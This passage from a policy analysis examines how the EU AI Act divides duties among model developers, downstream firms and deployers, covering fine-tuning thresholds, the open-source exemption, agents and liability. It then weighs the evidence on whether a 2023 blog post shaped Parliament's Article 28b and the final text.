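The Commission defends the test as easy to apply and says that it spares the vast majority of developers. It also argues that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of a very large modification, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This works reasonably well for systemic-risk models, whose providers must assess systemic risks anyway, but providers of other models have no comparable duty. Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, in *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning*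 (2025), propose combining a compute threshold with a check on whether the change creates or amplifies risks. This would catch the removal of safeguards, but small firms would have to assess risk where they can now rely on simple arithmetic. The Commission could partly adopt this approach without new legislation, because its threshold is only an indication and the underlying question already includes changes in systemic risk.

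The open-source exemption has a different weakness, which is that it removes the duty to inform downstream companies when they are least likely to have contact with the developer. The Act's justification is that an open model is already transparent, and for some purposes that is true. The software firm can test the weights for as long as it likes, and the developer must publish the model's capabilities and limitations to qualify for the exemption. But the firm cannot learn from the weights how the developer selected and checked the training data, which it may need to know to trace a bias against certain applicants, and the public summary may be too general to help. Requiring a short description of the data checks would take a volunteer little effort and would fill most of the gap.

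### Agents depend on what the developer discloses

An AI agent acts on its surroundings as well as producing text. A recruitment agent, for example, might search for candidates, rank them and send rejections. The European Commission considers that the existing rules for models and systems cover agents, so a company that builds an agent is normally a downstream provider.

The builder of an agent needs more information, however, because testing the agent requires knowing how the model behaves when it uses tools, takes many steps without supervision or reads a web page containing hostile instructions. The Act's minimum list of information for downstream providers covers tasks, formats and data, but not the results of the model developer's own tests, which go into the file for the AI Office. An agent may also combine several companies' models and tools. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation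 along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles the Act prescribes.

Keeping the general rules has advantages. Agents change quickly, so a special category for them could be out of date before it applied. Article 53 also requires information that gives a "good understanding" of a model's limitations, which a regulator could read as including known failures in agentic use. A builder may still need a summary of the failures that the developer found, even though developers have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets and detailed test results can help attackers.

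### Who compensates the applicant?

The AI Act divides duties between companies, but it does not give a rejected applicant a right to damages from any of them. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

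The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills only part of the gap. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer of a defective product and, in some cases, of a defective component, without proving fault. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it usually doesn't help someone who loses a job opportunity to a biased ranking.

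The main argument against adding more EU rules is that other law already applies. Under EU discrimination law, if an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. National law may also allow claims against the software firm or the developer. More EU rules would have added cost and uncertainty for all three companies. This argument is more convincing for the employer than for the other two companies. The applicant knows who rejected them, but probably not which model the tool uses, and documentation that a developer gives the AI Office is confidential. The employer may therefore pay for a fault in the model, and whether it can recover the money will depend largely on its contract with the software firm and that firm's contract with the developer.

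## Whether the post influenced the Act

At least one member of the Commission's negotiating team knew the post's ideas well, because she had co-written it. The Act contains several of those ideas, some in a weaker form. But this doesn't establish that the post is the reason they are there, since no negotiator is known to have credited it and most of the ideas could have reached the law in other ways.

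### Similar wording in Parliament's drafts

The best evidence of influence is that the post and a later European Parliament draft use nearly the same phrase. In February 2023, Küspert and colleagues urged lawmakers to keep obligations "independent from distribution channels". The draft, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), says that requirements for foundation models should be "independent of distribution channels". ("Foundation model" was Parliament's name for roughly what the post calls a GPAI model.) The draft's file name dates it 14 April 2023, two months after the post.

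The dates are consistent with influence, but "distribution channel" is ordinary business language. The draft also marks changes from a previous version, so the phrase may be older than April. The MEPs leading Parliament's work on the Act had presented their first proposals on general-purpose AI on 14 March, according to Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023).

Recital 60 of the position that Parliament adopted in June contains a less obvious parallel. It lists ways of supplying AI components, including APIs, open-source licences, "trained parameters resale" and "DIY kits to build models". The post's table of less common business practices includes selling copies of a model's weights and kits for people with little programming skill. These are unusual items to find in both lists. However, the same recital contains the list of development stages that closely matches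 Engler and Renda's, and the post cites their paper and other earlier work on the AI market. Parliament's staff may have taken the items from the post, from its authors in conversation, or from an older source.

Some of the April draft clearly predates the post. It includes a rule that the original provider of a system must give documentation and technical help to any company that turns that system into a high-risk one. This rule is marked with the number of an amendment that MEPs tabled in 2022. The passages on distribution channels have no such number, so they could have come from a later source, such as the post, but nothing in the draft identifies one.

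### Article 28b

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its legislative record. One of its amendments, Article 28b, set duties for every provider of a foundation model, whether the provider offered the model alone or inside a product, under an open-source licence, as a service, or through "other distribution channels".

Before release, the provider had to:

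- identify and reduce the risks it could foresee to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment, and to democratic government;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- test the model's performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, among other qualities;
- write documentation and instructions for downstream providers;
- set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

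The article also covered energy use, and it added duties on transparency, illegal content and copyright for generative AI.

This was close to the post's proposal. The core requirements were the same for every release strategy, but some duties after release could differ. Under a recital, a provider offering API access should cooperate with downstream providers for as long as the service ran, unless it gave them what they needed to comply without its help. A developer that had published its model would have had no similar ongoing relationship with downstream providers.

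Parliament had also dropped a rule from the April draft that would have made providers collect a name, address and proof of identity from each downstream company before it used the model. The rule would have applied equally to all providers, but it would have hindered open release, because a developer that let anyone download the weights could not collect these details as an API provider could when a customer signed up.

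Even the June text was not quite as clear on open-source models as Article 28b suggests. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* called it ambiguous because Recital 12b pointed towards leaving open-source development outside the rules. Open-source groups wanted lawmakers to go further in that direction. According to Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, they proposed baseline duties on transparency, data, documentation and risk assessment for all foundation models, with the rest of Article 28b applying only to models "made available on the market". They feared that duties such as running a quality management system would deter open-source developers and entrench large technology companies.

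### The autumn dispute and the December agreement

The "trilogues", in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text, ran through the autumn of 2023. France, Germany and Italy challenged Parliament's approach, and Gstrein and colleagues also list Spain, which held the Council presidency. Opponents of binding rules for foundation models favoured codes of conduct. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute replied that nobody could enforce such codes and that the burden would fall on application developers, who know less about the models. It cited an alliance representing 45,000 small digital firms.

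In December the presidency proposed a compromise. In a note to member states, the Council of the EU (2023) described it as a merger of the Council's and Parliament's positions that was "technology-neutral" and contained "only very limited obligations", supplemented by codes of practice. Extra duties would apply to models with systemic risk. *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), dated 6 December, defined that risk partly by whether harm could spread "at scale across the value chain". Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December after a 36-hour session.

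The compromise kept duties for upstream providers but removed many of the specific requirements. For example, a developer who published a mid-sized language model under an open-source licence would have had to assess the model's risks, test it, document it and register it under Article 28b of Parliament's text. Under the adopted Act, the developer's main duties are to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, provided the model has no systemic risk and qualifies for the open-source exemption. Parliament's text would have imposed the same core duties if the developer offered the model through an API, whereas the Act imposes more duties on the API version than on the open-source one.

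In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer (2024) writes that the Commission and the Spanish presidency guided the agreement. She traces much of its substance to Parliament and its structure to the Council, with elements of two EU laws on online platforms. The post had little influence on the systemic-risk tier, the largest addition to the rules for models. It did not propose a separate tier or a compute threshold. Kutterer traces the threshold to research on AI governance and says that it entered the debate late. Negotiators considered figures between 10²¹ and 10²⁶ FLOP before settling on 10²⁵.

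### What the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for

The post reached the negotiations through at least one documented route, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), a briefing for the trilogues. The briefing is dated October on its cover and September in its text, and lists Connor Dunlop as its contact. It cites the post three times to support the points that control depends on how a provider distributes a model, that an API provider keeps significant control, and that companies can make money indirectly from open-source models.

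The briefing uses the post to describe the problem but attributes the solution, regulation "regardless of distribution channel", to Parliament. Parliament had already adopted Article 28b by then, so the briefing could only have affected what survived the trilogues. Its requests were also far more specific than the post's, so they are easier to check against the final text.

The institute got the central AI Office it wanted. It also asked negotiators to drop Article 4c, the Council's exemption for providers that excluded high-risk uses. They dropped it, but Article 25 keeps a similar exemption for providers of general-purpose systems. The Act partly met the institute's request that the AI Office be able to add duties for exceptionally capable models, since the Commission can designate models as having systemic risk.

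"The value chain of general-purpose AI" argued against open-source exemptions, but the Act includes them, except for systemic-risk models. The post allowed for partial exemptions, granted by the AI Office, for models built for public benefit. The Act instead exempts any model that meets the conditions on licensing, openness and charging.

The Act also does not require third-party assessment of every foundation model before release. The institute's briefing had called for accredited outsiders to do this, because research on auditing had found self-assessment and audits by hired contractors to be less reliable. Parliament had not proposed this either. It wrote in its Recital 60h that expertise to assess such models was lacking and that "third-party auditing methods are still under development". The institute had also recommended requiring developers to release models in stages, starting with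 limited access, but the Act does not include this requirement.

After the agreement, Dunlop said in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute* that the planned code of practice looked like an "industry-led voluntary code", and he wanted the EU to make its outcomes binding.

### The authors' roles

Sabrina Küspert had the most direct access to the negotiations. According to her profile on the Bennett School of Public Policy website, she negotiated the Act for the Commission as a seconded expert and later became a policy officer at the AI Office, working on general-purpose AI. The profile also lists an earlier fellowship at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, but gives no dates. On 20 July 2023, the think tank published a report she co-wrote on the risks of general-purpose AI. She may therefore have joined the Commission only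 after Parliament adopted its position, though the publication date does not prove it.

Dunlop was the Ada Lovelace Institute's European public policy lead by 1 October 2023, when Hendrix (2023), in *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations*, interviewed him about the briefing. A later profile, *Connor Dunlop*, lists him as EU and global governance lead and mentions that he had worked on the Act in public affairs before joining the institute. Nicolas Moës was publishing on the Act's enforcement with The Future Society, a policy organisation, in 2023. By 16 November 2026 he was vice-chair of the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office on general-purpose models, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

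Given these careers, the authors' views probably reached people who shaped or now apply the Act, but this does not show that anyone used the post. Küspert represented the Commission in the negotiations, not her co-authors, and the post carries a note that its views are the authors' own. Moës's position on the panel is evidence of his standing in 2026, long after the text was final. The authors may have influenced the Act more through personal contact than through publication, in which case the post would be only one record of their views.

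### The post and the Act compared

In the table below, "rejected" means only that the Act takes a different approach, not that negotiators considered the post's proposal and voted it down.

| The post's position | The adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assign duties to the best-equipped company | Separate duties for model providers, system providers and deployers | Adopted |
| Same design, quality and reliability requirements for every release strategy | Equal duties for systemic-risk models; lighter documentation duties for other open-source models | Partly adopted |
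| Adapt compliance and enforcement to the business model | The Commission can update its guidelines, but open release also changes the duties themselves | Partly adopted |
| Define GPAI with evidence about degrees of generality | "Significant generality", with training compute as a stand-in | Partly adopted |
| Distinguish volunteers from companies that use open source commercially | Licence, openness and charging decide the exemption, not motive | Rejected |
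| Build technical expertise in government | An AI Office and a Scientific Panel | Adopted |
| Possibly let academics and civil society assess models | Independent experts advise the AI Office; researchers have no general right of access | Partly adopted |
| Involve affected people | An Advisory Forum includes civil society, but affected people have no guaranteed say in model design | Partly adopted |

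The post and the Act do overlap, but this is weak evidence that the post influenced the Act, because most of the shared positions are so general. Almost any government regulating a complex technology would want expert staff, for example. The post's most distinctive position was that requirements should be equal for every release strategy. Parliament's position came close to this, but the final Act moved away from it.

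### Other explanations for the overlap

ChatGPT is the simplest explanation for the new attention to upstream providers. Kutterer points out that the Council settled its position days after ChatGPT's launch, while Parliament was slower and had time to respond. On 17 April 2023, twelve MEPs called for rules on powerful general-purpose AI in an open letter. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) linked the letter to warnings from experts. Dunlop told Hendrix that ChatGPT had changed how these systems were seen. In the same answer, which did not mention the post, he said that negotiators had come to recognise how hard it was for a small firm to comply without access to a model's data.

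Unlike ChatGPT, the Council's 2022 text might explain why the rules should ignore release strategy. Its definition of a general-purpose system applied "irrespective of how" the system reached the market. The adopted Act's definition uses "regardless of the way", which is closer to the Council's wording than to the post's. This similarity is the most serious problem for the claim that the post influenced the Act, since the Council's text came two months earlier. Engler and Renda's 2022 paper had already examined how control varies along the value chain, but it cannot explain the equal treatment of release strategies, because it recommended exempting the publication of open-source models.

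Parliament also had its own reason. According to Gstrein and colleagues, Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, described Parliament's aim in 2023 as a "holistic value chain" perspective. This meant finding and reducing problems such as language bias early in development, whatever the eventual application. Küspert and colleagues wanted much the same thing, but Zenner did not say in that description where Parliament got the idea.

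Other organisations made similar arguments. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* announced a brief, with 57 further signatories, that opposed exempting the original developers of general-purpose AI. Hendrix (2023) covered the brief in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* on 13 April, one day before the date on Parliament's draft, so the brief probably came too late to shape that draft. In July the Future of Life Institute (2023) praised Parliament for clearly allocating responsibility along the value chain, and in September AlgorithmWatch (2023) asked for clearer definitions of the companies' roles. These two texts came too late to inspire Parliament's approach, though they could have helped to defend it in the trilogues.

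Later academic work has cited the post. For example, *The AI Value Chain* (2025), from the Bennett School of Public Policy, cites it on the difference between API and open-source access. This shows that the post's description of the market was still useful after the Act was final, but not whether the post influenced the negotiations.

No negotiator has acknowledged the post, but that does not rule out influence, because legislators seldom say which blog posts they have read. The most useful evidence on Parliament's text would be the draft before April's, with a record of who proposed the words on distribution channels. The most useful evidence on the final agreement would be the Commission's proposals to the negotiators, which Kutterer says are not publicly available. Without such records, the evidence shows only that the post may have contributed to Parliament's wording on distribution channels.
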